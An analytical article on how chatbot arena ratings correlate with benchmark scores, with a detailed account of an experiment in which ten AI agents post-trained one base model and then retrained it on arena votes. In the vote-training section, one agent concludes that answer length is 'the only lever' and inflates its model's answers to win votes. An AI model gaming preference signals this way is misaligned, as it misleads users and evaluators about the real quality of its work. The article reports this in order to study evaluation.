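Published correlations between arena ratings and other measures of chatbots range from well below zero to 0.94. The correlations of 0.81 for inferences with "if" and "might" and 0.825 for syllogisms are among the highest for tests with an answer key, so a new comparison would probably find a weaker one. Much of the variation depends on which models researchers compared, how hard the test was and whether they built it to match the arena, and has little to do with voters.

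The studies use three coefficients. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings. Pearson's correlation, *r*, compares the scores themselves, so the sizes of the gaps matter. Kendall's τ (tau) is the share of model pairs that the two lists order alike minus the share they order differently, so a τ of 0.48 means that the lists agree on 74% of pairs. τ is usually lower than ρ on the same data. If scores follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.48 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67.

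### Tests with an answer key

Three papers compared arena ratings with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and got very different results. *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) found *r* = 0.77 for models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found ρ = 0.56 for nine models, none of which now ranks above 264th on Arena. *CryptoX* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found only 0.19. Because all three used the same test, the differences must come mainly from the choice of models, the type of coefficient or chance.

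Shi and colleagues also made familiar benchmarks harder by replacing some of the words in each question with emoji codes. They gave the model the codebook, and it had to decode the question before answering. Scores on this test, CryptoBench, correlated at about 0.6 with arena ratings. One likely reason is that the coding widened the spread in accuracy among models. Among proprietary models, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from about 6.6 percentage points with no coded words to 11.7 with ten.

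CryptoBench also tests instruction following, sometimes unintentionally. DeepSeek-R1 answered 93% of the uncoded MMLU questions correctly. When the prompt asked for a number instead of a letter, its score fell to 61%, while OpenAI's o1 fell only from 94% to 92.5%. The new format required no extra knowledge, so DeepSeek-R1 probably ignored it. A higher correlation on such a test could therefore reflect either better reasoning or closer attention to instructions.

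Other tests with answer keys fall in between. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) uses private questions, which models are less likely to have seen in training, and reports a ρ of up to 0.70. In the French arena, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Arias-Duart and colleagues found a stronger correlation among larger models than among small ones, but they had only eight larger models, with roughly 27 to 72 billion parameters, and nine small ones. With so few models, the difference could be chance. A wider range of ability among the larger models doesn't obviously explain it. On the November 2026 leaderboard, the larger models ranked from 289th to 373rd, and the small ones that Arena lists ranked from 324th to about 400th.

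The correlation can depend more on a benchmark's language than on its subject. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes an arena for Basque. Average accuracy on Basque benchmarks correlated with the arena results at ρ above 0.80, but Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average, and some Spanish and English ones had a large negative correlation. Training a model on more Basque had made it worse in other languages. This fits poorly with the simplest general-ability explanation, in which a better model is better at nearly everything.

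Common sense is another exception. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked models whether they agreed with thousands of everyday statements and whether most people would. Models were scored on how well they matched and predicted the human majority's view, since there was no answer key. Across 24 models, the correlation between this score and arena rating was 0.22 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.57). One version of GPT-4 was rated 90 points above GPT-3.5, so it would be expected to win about 63% of head-to-head votes between them, but it scored 78.4% on common sense compared with 76.8% for GPT-3.5.

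### Tests that imitate voting

Benchmarks in which an LLM judge picks the better of two answers usually agree with arenas more closely than benchmarks with an answer key do. In Zhao and colleagues' 2024 comparison, three judge-graded benchmarks had correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 with arena ratings, compared with 0.37 for GPQA and 0.56 for MMLU. Their own system, in which models debate each other before a committee of five LLM judges, reached 0.92.

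That agreement is weak evidence about reasoning, because a judge may share the voters' preferences. If both prefer long, neatly formatted answers, their rankings will match whether or not the answers are right. Judge-graded results therefore belong in a separate group in any test of whether votes track accuracy.

In *League of LLMs* (2025), models graded one another's mathematics. The resulting ranking correlated about as strongly with the arena's mathematics ranking, which is based on human votes (ρ = 0.71), as with MATH-500, a test with known answers (ρ = 0.74).

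*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, which found weaker agreement with voters. It used Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 750 prompts drawn from the arena. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers of 22 models with those of a single "anchor" model, and the researchers repeated this with each model as the anchor. The resulting rankings had an average τ of 0.48 with the human arena ranking. The lowest τ, 0.32, came from using the strongest model, o3, as the anchor. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, those prompts couldn't show how the other models ranked against each other.

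The choice of anchor explains only part of the disagreement. When the same judge compared every pair of models, its ranking had an average τ of 0.90 with its anchor-based rankings, much higher than its agreement with the voters.

### Measures built to predict arena ratings

The highest correlations mostly come from researchers who wanted a cheap substitute for an arena. Spangher and colleagues tried a few ways of combining several benchmarks into one score and kept the one that best matched arena ratings, with a correlation of *r* = 0.92. That figure probably overstates how well the score would predict the ratings of new models, because they chose the method by how well it fit the ratings they already had.

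The mix of tests also shows how little a high correlation can reveal about its cause. Six of the 14 component tests are about social bias and only two cover college mathematics and computer science, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from the 0.92 correlation that arena visitors vote mainly on social bias.

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, asked 24 models to act as judges and measured how consistently each one favoured the same model in a pairing. This consistency, measured without answer keys or human votes, had a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's own arena rating.

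Newer tools estimate ratings directly. *JudgeArena* (2026) has an LLM judge score 1,000 comparisons between a new model and models from released arena data. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tested eight judges in 13 languages. For Czech, which had only 217 prompts, the better of two calibrations produced ratings that differed from the human ratings by 81 points on average, about three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in late November 2026.

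For web research, *DR-Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of ρ = 0.94 but only *r* = 0.74 with human rankings of search models. Two rankings of six models would have a ρ of 0.94 if they differed only by one swap of adjacent models. Existing research benchmarks correlated negatively with the same human rankings.

Researchers can also raise a correlation by giving some questions more weight. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy on five benchmarks with a ranking of models by helpfulness. The ranking came from a reward model (a program trained to predict human preferences), so it only simulates voting. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, plain average accuracy had a ρ of 0.15 with the ranking. When the researchers weighted each question using weights learned from smaller models, ρ rose to 0.71.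 With another reward model, it rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. Plain averaging therefore lost most of the information about preferences that the benchmarks contained.

### The correlations side by side

The table lists tests with an answer key first, then tests graded by models, then other measures. For *League of LLMs* and *DR-Arena*, the number of models is inferred from the coefficients.

| Study | Date | Models | Measure | Correlation with the arena |
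|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer key** | | | | |
| Poddar and colleagues | Dec 2025 | 12, from very small to leading | Syllogisms | ρ = 0.825 |
| *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* | 2024 | Chat models of 2023–24 | "If" and "might" inferences | 0.81 |
| *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* | Jun 2025 | Models in a Basque arena | Basque benchmarks | ρ > 0.80 |
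| Spangher and colleagues | Apr 2025 | 14 leading models of 2024 | MMLU | *r* = 0.77 |
| *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* | Jul 2025 | General chat models | Private questions | ρ up to 0.70 |
| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | 26 chat models | 12 benchmarks combined | 0.62 |
| Shi and colleagues | 2025 | Open and proprietary models | CryptoBench | ρ = 0.57 and 0.61 |
| Shi and colleagues | 2025 | Open and proprietary models | MMLU | ρ = 0.19 |
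| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | MMLU | ρ = 0.56 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | GPQA | ρ = 0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | Open LLM Leaderboard (six benchmarks) | ρ = −0.15 |
| Arias-Duart and colleagues | 2025 | 9 small, 8 larger | Medical questions | Moderate, stronger for larger models |
| **Graded by models** | | | | |
| *DR-Arena* | Jan 2026 | 6 search models | Web research | ρ = 0.94, *r* = 0.74 |
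| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | Debates judged by a committee | ρ = 0.92 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024 | 9 | Three judge-graded benchmarks | ρ = 0.82 to 0.86 |
| *League of LLMs* | Jul 2025 | 8 | Mathematics | ρ = 0.71 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 2026 | 22 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | τ = 0.48 on average |
| **Other measures** | | | | |
| Spangher and colleagues | Apr 2025 | 14 leading models of 2024 | Benchmarks combined to match the arena | *r* = 0.92 |
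| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 2025 | 24, wide range | Consistency as a judge | *r* = 0.91 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2025 | 24, wide range | Agreement with human majorities | *r* = 0.22 |

### Few models and saturated tests

Most of these coefficients are rough estimates. Zhao and colleagues' MMLU result, a ρ of 0.56 across nine models, has a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.90 under the adjusted formula for rank correlations. It is compatible with both the 0.19 that Shi and colleagues found and the 0.825 for syllogisms.

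Some of the correlations were probably calculated from fewer models than it appears. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8286 for one judge-graded benchmark, which is possible with six models but not with nine models without ties. Spangher and colleagues tested 14 models, but their p-values fit about nine models for the correlation of 0.92 and 12 for the correlation of 0.77. A few benchmark or arena scores may have been missing.

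*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked five models on conversations in European languages. Its ranking had a τ of 0.60 with LMArena and 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, and the paper calls these figures descriptive. A τ of 0.60 means that the two rankings put eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order. About 12% of random orders would match LMArena at least that closely.

A test that is too easy also lowers the correlation. Suppose several models would each solve about 96% of questions like those in MATH-500. On 500 questions, chance alone moves a score by up to 1.7 percentage points either way, which is enough to completely reorder the models. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) found that 14 models' scores on MATH-500 were clustered near the top and agreed less well with other benchmarks than their scores on harder tests did.

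Tests now reach this point quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions often used to compare leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) shows Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 all scoring 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, so no arena ranking of those four could correlate with their scores on that test.

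### Range restriction

Comparing only models of similar strength also weakens a correlation, even if nothing about the voters or the test changes. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose that arena rating and accuracy have a correlation *r* across models of every strength. A researcher then keeps only models from a narrower band of ratings, so that the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was. The new correlation is

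$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, ratings account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in accuracy, and other things account for the remaining 36%. If the spread of ratings, taken here as the measure of ability, shrinks to 30%, the first part shrinks to 0.64 × 0.3² = 0.0576. The other part stays at 0.36. Ratings now account for 0.0576/0.4176, or about 14%, of the variation that remains. The correlation is the square root of that share:

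$$r' = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{1 - 0.64 + 0.0576}} = \frac{0.24}{0.646} \approx 0.37$$

The correlation would be 0.55 with half the original spread and 0.13 with a tenth of it. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the scatter is equal at every level, and that the researcher picks models by rating. Picking them by underlying ability would usually lower the correlation more, because ratings and accuracy both measure ability imperfectly. If ability were the only link between ratings and accuracy and correlated equally with each, 0.8 would fall to about 0.26.

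The effect appears in real data from Ramaswamy and colleagues. Their 24 models had ratings from 1008 to 1315 and fell into three rough clusters. The correlation was 0.91 across all the models, but 0.74 in the low cluster, 0.76 in the middle one and 0.12 in the high one. If each cluster covered a third of the rating range, the formula would predict about 0.59 in all three. With about eight models in each cluster, chance could explain the differences from that prediction, but it would matter a good deal if the correlation really did weaken among the highest-rated models.

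Gutierrez and colleagues' simulated preferences show a similar decline. The correlation (ρ) between average accuracy and the helpfulness ranking was 0.33 among models with at least 30 billion parameters and 0.15 among those with at least 70 billion.

The models in the syllogism study varied widely in strength, which tends to raise the correlation. But people who consult a leaderboard are usually choosing among models near the top. On Arena, 26 points separate first place from tenth, about a tenth of the gap between first and 310th. If the correlation across that full range were 0.8, the range-restriction formula would predict a correlation of about 0.13 among the top ten.

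### The leading models of late 2026

Current scores fit this pattern. The table combines Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 with results from two reasoning tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of abstract puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to explore them to work out the rules and the goal. The human baseline is 100%.

| Model | Arena rank | Arena rating | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
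|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 1503 | – | 0.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1502 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1501 | – | 0.18% |
| Beam 1.0 | 117 | – | 23.5% | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 149 | – | 1.9% | – |

Most of the test scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs both tests. The ARC-AGI-3 score for Opus 4.6 comes from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, and the score for Opus 4.7 comes from the blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

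Arena rankings track ARC-AGI-2 scores well when the models' scores are far apart. Both put the three leading models with ARC-AGI-2 scores far above Beam 1.0 and Nemotron. Among those three, ARC-AGI-2 scores differ by less than three points, and the arena ranks the models in a different order.

Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2, are one point apart in the arena, so voters should split almost evenly between them. But on ARC-AGI-3, one scored 0.25% and the other 97.72%.

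Some of that gap may come from the testing setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. The November scores in the table seem to come from the more favourable setup, and the two Opus scores date from the spring. Reasoning effort may also differ between the arena and the test. Even so, a better setup is unlikely to explain a rise from near 0% to near 100%. The Decoder reported intermediate scores as newer models appeared, including 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

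The ratings could be even without voters having made mistakes. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat, and most everyday questions don't require a model to discover the rules of an unknown game. If both models answer such questions well, voters have few chances to see that one is stronger. An arena can therefore become saturated too, at least for the prompts people usually type.

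Rank correlation barely reflects the 97-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2. For the five models with ARC-AGI-3 scores, ρ is still a respectable 0.70. These five are simply the models with scores on both measures, so a different selection could give a very different result.

Epoch AI's overall capability index also ranks models differently from Arena. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index (Hong, 2026). On Arena, Fable 5.2 was eighth and no OpenAI model was in the top 15, though GPT-6.2 was so new that it may not have had enough votes to be listed.

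## Ten models trained from one base model

Chatbots on a public leaderboard usually differ in size, age and training data, so it's hard to tell why two rankings of them agree. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed much of that variation by having ten AI agents each train a copy of the same base model, which had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The researchers compared the ten resulting assistants on benchmarks and in a small arena of their own. The agents then received the arena votes and trained their models further, which makes it possible to check whether ratings and benchmark scores rise together.

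### How the experiment worked

The base model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, has about 30 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The agents did only the post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, served as a reference.

The agents included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The first stage lasted six days, and each agent could use 1,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used to train models. The agents chose their own data and methods. They were told to produce the strongest possible model and warned that it would be judged both on hidden tests and by people, but the instructions included no benchmark names.

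Huang and colleagues then ran 20 benchmarks. Six covered knowledge and reasoning, four covered instructions and chat, and four covered safety. Mathematics, coding and long documents had two each. To put scores on a common scale, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant each model had closed:

$$\text{progress} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{base model's score}}{\text{NVIDIA assistant's score} - \text{base model's score}}$$

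On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, the base model scored 14.6%, NVIDIA's assistant 66.0% and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 46.0%. The Astra-trained model closed 31.4 of the 51.4 points between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant, or 61% of the gap. Each model's overall progress is the median share of the gap it closed across the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant led the base model by more than 10 points.

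The arena ran for four days, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. Voting worked as on Arena, except that visitors could also draw a question from a bank. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, and discarded every vote from a browser if most of its votes failed this check. They also included pairs with one off-topic answer as attention checks, and voters passed 100 of the 102.

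Filtering left 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes. The ratings use the 795 of those that came from conversations without web search, and they count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win.

### Benchmarks and votes after six days

The table lists the ten models in order of arena rating, before any adjustment for style.

| Agent that trained the model | Overall progress | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Arena rating |
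|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 46.0% | 20.0% | 1161 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 45.2% | 6.7% | 1064 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 42.6% | 11.2% | 1043 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 992 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 48.3% | 6.7% | 983 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 37.1% | 10.4% | 967 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 962 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 936 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 10.3% | 66.7% | 913 |
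| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 23.0% | 10.0% | 796 |

Overall progress correlated with arena rating (ρ = 0.73), so benchmark results and voter preferences agreed fairly well even though all ten models had the same size and pre-training. Computing time didn't explain the ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, and voters preferred its model to two whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

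But three of the 12 benchmarks in the progress score (WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge) use an LLM to grade chat answers, and its grades may depend on the same tastes as the votes. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.53. With ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so the agreement is no longer clear.

WildBench by itself had a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, and no model's rank on it was more than one place from its rank with voters. That isn't very surprising, since the benchmark uses real users' requests and *WildBench* (2024) had already reported a strong correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings. Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.85.

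Scores on some tests with an answer key also tracked the votes. The correlation was 0.82 for SciCode (a test of scientific programming), 0.77 for GPQA Diamond, and 0.75 for BBEH (a collection of very hard reasoning tasks). The BBEH result calls for some caution because all ten models scored between 2.5 and 3.9 out of 100, so small differences decided their order.

Scores on competition mathematics didn't track the votes. The correlation was 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT. Both tests were too hard to rank the weaker models reliably. Apart from the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3, none scored above 20% on AIME's 30 problems or above 12.1% on HMMT's 33, and three solved no AIME problems. Without the Muse-trained model, the AIME correlation rises to 0.45.

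### The AIME leader that placed eighth

The Muse-trained model solved two-thirds of the AIME problems, over three times as many as the next best of the ten, NVIDIA's assistant, which solved 21.7% with its reasoning mode off. Leaked answers don't explain the lead, because Huang and colleagues found only one of the problems in the training data, and it was worth at most 3.3 percentage points.

The best reasoner of the ten models placed ninth with voters, or eighth with style control, which adjusts ratings for length and formatting.

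A better explanation is that voters rarely saw the model reason at full length. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model on long worked solutions, and the model's correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The arena allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 on the benchmark, which also allowed more on a second attempt if the model ran out. In 8.6% of the model's arena answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to prompt the model for a final answer.

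Mathematics also made up only about 12% of the questions the researchers could sort by topic. A model that reasons for a long time before giving a short answer can do very well on AIME and still disappoint someone who wants advice or an explanation. Its low ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether people value correct reasoning when they can see it.

### The missing answer line

GPQA Diamond requires every answer to end with a line such as "Answer: B". The model trained by Step 5 Preview left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers, so the scoring program marked them wrong. Its official score was 2.3%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

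About 45% of the 80 answers that included the line were right, which is close to the Astra-trained model's score. Those 80 may not be typical, but if the model had scored 45% on all the questions, it would have placed around third on GPQA, and the correlation with votes would have dropped from 0.77 to roughly 0.6. So some of the correlation between GPQA scores and votes seems to come from a model whose answers broke a formatting rule and which also happened to be unpopular.

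Formatting rules can also weaken a correlation. The GLM-trained model ranked second with voters but scored 2.6 on MRCR, a test of finding details in long conversations. It had left the required opening off 400 of its 485 answers. That omission wouldn't matter much in an arena, where few people ask for such an opening.

### Longer answers

Voters tended to prefer longer answers. Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between two answers of unequal length. It won 57% of the time when the two were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Across the ten models, median answer length correlated with arena rating at 0.78, slightly more strongly than benchmark progress did.

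Some of these votes may have gone against answers that were too short to be useful, such as a one-line reply to a request for advice. The DeepSeek-trained model, which finished last, had a median answer length of 61 tokens, and about a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters.

Style control narrowed the spread of the ten ratings from 365 points to 208, which suggests that voters' preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers accounts for a good deal of the difference between models. But the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress fell only from 0.73 to 0.72, so that preference doesn't explain why the better-liked models also did better on the benchmarks.

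### Training on the votes

For the second stage, each agent received the comparisons involving its model, which numbered between 213 and 276. Each comparison included both answers and the vote, but not the other model's name. The agent had three more days and half the original computing budget. The researchers then repeated the benchmarks and opened a new arena with the ten retrained models and NVIDIA's unchanged assistant.

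Ratings from two separate arenas aren't directly comparable, so Huang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's style-controlled rating and that of NVIDIA's assistant within each arena. In the table, a positive rating change means that a model's rating rose relative to the assistant's.

| Agent that trained the model | Median answer length (tokens) | Rating change | Change in overall progress (points) |
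|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | +172 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | +98 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | +68 | −18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | +60 | +3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | +45 | +3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | +10 | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | +9 | −2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +6 | +11 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −13 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −14 | +4 |

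Eight of the ten models gained points, with a median gain of 28 across all ten. Benchmark progress hardly changed, with a median gain of 2 points, and the two changes were unrelated (ρ = −0.19).

The DeepSeek-trained model rose from last place to third. Its agent trained it on the winning answers from its comparisons, repeated 60 times and mixed with general data, and wrote new standing instructions for it. The model's answers became about eight times as long. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, rose from 14.9% to 26.9%, while its GPQA score fell from 23.0% to 20.3%. The improvement in coding is hardly enough to explain how far the model rose in the voters' rankings.

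The MiniMax-trained model rose from fifth to second while its benchmark progress fell from 57% to 39%. Much of that fall was due to formatting. The model left the answer line out of 1,435 GPQA answers in the second stage, up from 80 in the first, and its GPQA score dropped from 48.3% to 4.7%. Among the answers that included the line, about 51% were right in the first stage and 50% in the second, so there is little sign that the model got worse at science.

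The MiniMax-trained model also accounts for much of the apparent drop in agreement between benchmark progress and style-controlled rating. Their correlation fell from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30 in the second, but it would have been about 0.59 in the second if that model had kept its earlier progress score. The correlation between the changes in the two measures is close to zero even without that model, at −0.07.

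The agents drew their own conclusions from the votes. Some noticed incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals, and tried to fix them. One decided that length was "the only lever" and pushed its model towards longer answers. Another chose between versions of its model using a program that predicted votes about as well as answer length alone did.

### How precise the results are

With only ten models, the correlations are very uncertain. Under the adjusted formula for rank correlations, the 95% interval for the first-stage correlation of 0.73 runs from 0.09 to 0.94. The interval for the correlation of −0.19 between the changes runs from −0.74 to 0.50, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible.

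The ratings are uncertain too, since the two stages together had only 1,891 rated votes. In the first stage, the style-controlled intervals of the models in second to seventh place all overlapped. NVIDIA's assistant joined that arena only on the third day, and its rating of 1094 could plausibly have been anywhere from 990 to 1200. Every gain in the table is measured against it, so if its first rating was 28 points too high, half the models made no real gain. But an error of this kind would shift all ten gains by the same amount, so it can't explain why they were unrelated to the benchmarks.

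The experiment also can't show that the votes caused the gains, because no agent had three extra days without votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its votes, and its model still gained 68 points. Some of the voters were attending a conference on language models. Each agent ran only once, on one base model, and another run might have produced a different order.

### What this means for the three explanations

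General ability explains the second stage least well. If ratings rise only when a model becomes more capable, the models that gained most with voters should have gained on the benchmarks too, and they didn't. It fits the first stage better. Size and pre-training can't have caused the agreement there, but good post-training can improve a model at many things at once. The Astra-trained model, which ranked first both with voters and in overall progress, may be an example.

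The evidence on instruction following is mixed. Scores on IFBench, which uses a program to check whether answers meet precise constraints, had a correlation of 0.57 with the votes in the first stage and about 0.5 in the second. The MiniMax-trained model is again an exception. Its IFBench score fell from 25.0% to 16.3% while its rating from voters rose. Among the other nine models, the second-stage correlation was at least 0.85, but that figure depends on excluding the exception. Models whose IFBench scores improved more did not tend to gain more in rating (ρ = −0.17).

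Presentation fits the second stage best as an explanation, since it could raise ratings while accuracy stayed flat. But length can't fully explain the ratings, because the Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the Astra-trained model kept its place after cutting its answers by about 40%. Huang and colleagues think that people wanted complete, detailed answers to their own questions, whereas most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format. Completeness is hard to classify as substance or style, because an answer that leaves out half of what someone asked for is worse in both.

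## Whether instruction following is the link

Poddar and colleagues' explanation is that arena rank measures how well a model follows instructions, and that following instructions is what makes a model reason correctly. If either claim is false, instruction following can't be the main link between the two rankings. Most of the evidence other researchers have collected on both claims is unfavourable, though much of it concerns a narrow kind of instruction.

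### Which skills arena ratings reflect

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared arena ratings with eight separate skills. They ran 60 models, 13 of which had arena ratings, on 44 tasks. They then used factor analysis to look for groups of tasks on which the same models tend to do well, since each group suggests a shared skill. Their version of the method treats the skills as uncorrelated, so a model's instruction-following score should leave out whatever already counts as general understanding.

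| Skill | Typical tasks | Correlation with arena rating (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Spotting paraphrases, judging whether a review is positive | 0.70 |
| Specialist knowledge | Medical, legal and science questions | 0.65 |
| Long documents | Summarising a text, answering questions about it | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgement | Recognising toxic comments | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA, synthetic science problems | 0.29 |
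| Instruction following | Truthful answers to open questions | 0.25 |
| Precision | Exact summaries, mathematics | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | −0.81 |

With 13 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 or below about -0.55 to be distinguishable from chance. Only the correlations for general understanding, specialist knowledge and entailment are that strong.

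Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall of facts. In their view, voters undervalue careful reasoning because it takes effort to check, and reward instruction following only when a prompt calls for it. The claim about instruction following is plausible, but the researchers didn't sort the votes by prompt to test it.

The correlation of 0.25 is much lower than expected if arena rank mainly measured instruction following. But its 95% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.71, so instruction following could matter as much as general understanding seems to.

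The skill is also poorly measured. None of the 44 tasks specifically tests instruction following. Language models proposed the label after reading descriptions of the most relevant tasks, and the researchers then refined it. One of those tasks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on this skill, which accounts for nearly half the variation among all 60 models. The skill may therefore partly reflect whatever Gemini 1.5 Pro did unusually well.

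The entailment result is hard to reconcile with the syllogism study. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is close to judging a syllogism, yet the higher-rated models did worse at it. On RTE, one such task, the correlation with arena rating was −0.83, compared with 0.825 for syllogisms.

Maimon and colleagues suggest that models good at formal entailment write cautious, rigid answers that voters dislike. They didn't examine the arena answers, so this is a guess. Formatting may be a better explanation. The researchers kept models that gave a valid output on as few as half the examples, so a verbose model could lose many points on a task that requires a one-word label without being worse at logic. Some of the best scores on this skill came from Falcon-7B-Instruct and two Koala models, small chatbots from 2023, which makes it doubtful that the skill is mostly about reasoning.

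### Votes on prompts with explicit requirements

Arena's own rankings seem to support the first claim more strongly, since its instruction-following ranking is the category ranking closest to the overall one.

The overall ranking and the instruction-following ranking both come from people voting for the answer they prefer. On prompts with explicit requirements, voters can still choose the friendlier or more thorough answer. The overall ranking also includes the instruction-following votes, so the two rankings would agree to some extent whatever voters cared about.

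To test whether following instructions wins votes, researchers need to measure it without using votes. IFBench, introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), combines real users' requests with 58 kinds of rule that a program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In the experiment with ten models trained from one base model, IFBench scores had a correlation of 0.57 with arena ratings, which suggests a link but could be due to chance.

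### Better reasoners that obey less

If following instructions makes a model reason correctly, the two abilities should improve together. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the MathIF benchmark, which adds one to three rules to each of 420 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. A rule might ban commas, require an answer in Chinese or specify the exact closing sentence. The benchmark checked separately whether the model obeyed every rule and whether its final answer was right, so a model could pass one check and fail the other.

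In a test of 23 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, Qwen3-14B was the best at following instructions. It followed all the rules on only 50.7% of the problems.

The researchers also trained four base models to reason better, first on long worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. Qwen2.5-7B more than doubled its average mathematics score, but the number of problems on which it followed every rule fell from 67 to 32. The other three models also followed every rule on fewer problems than before. However, they had done so on only about 10% of problems before the training, and each dropped by at most nine problems, which could be chance.

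Longer reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that it puts too much text between the rules and the answer. When they added a reminder of the rules at the end of a model's reasoning, the model followed them more often but solved fewer problems.

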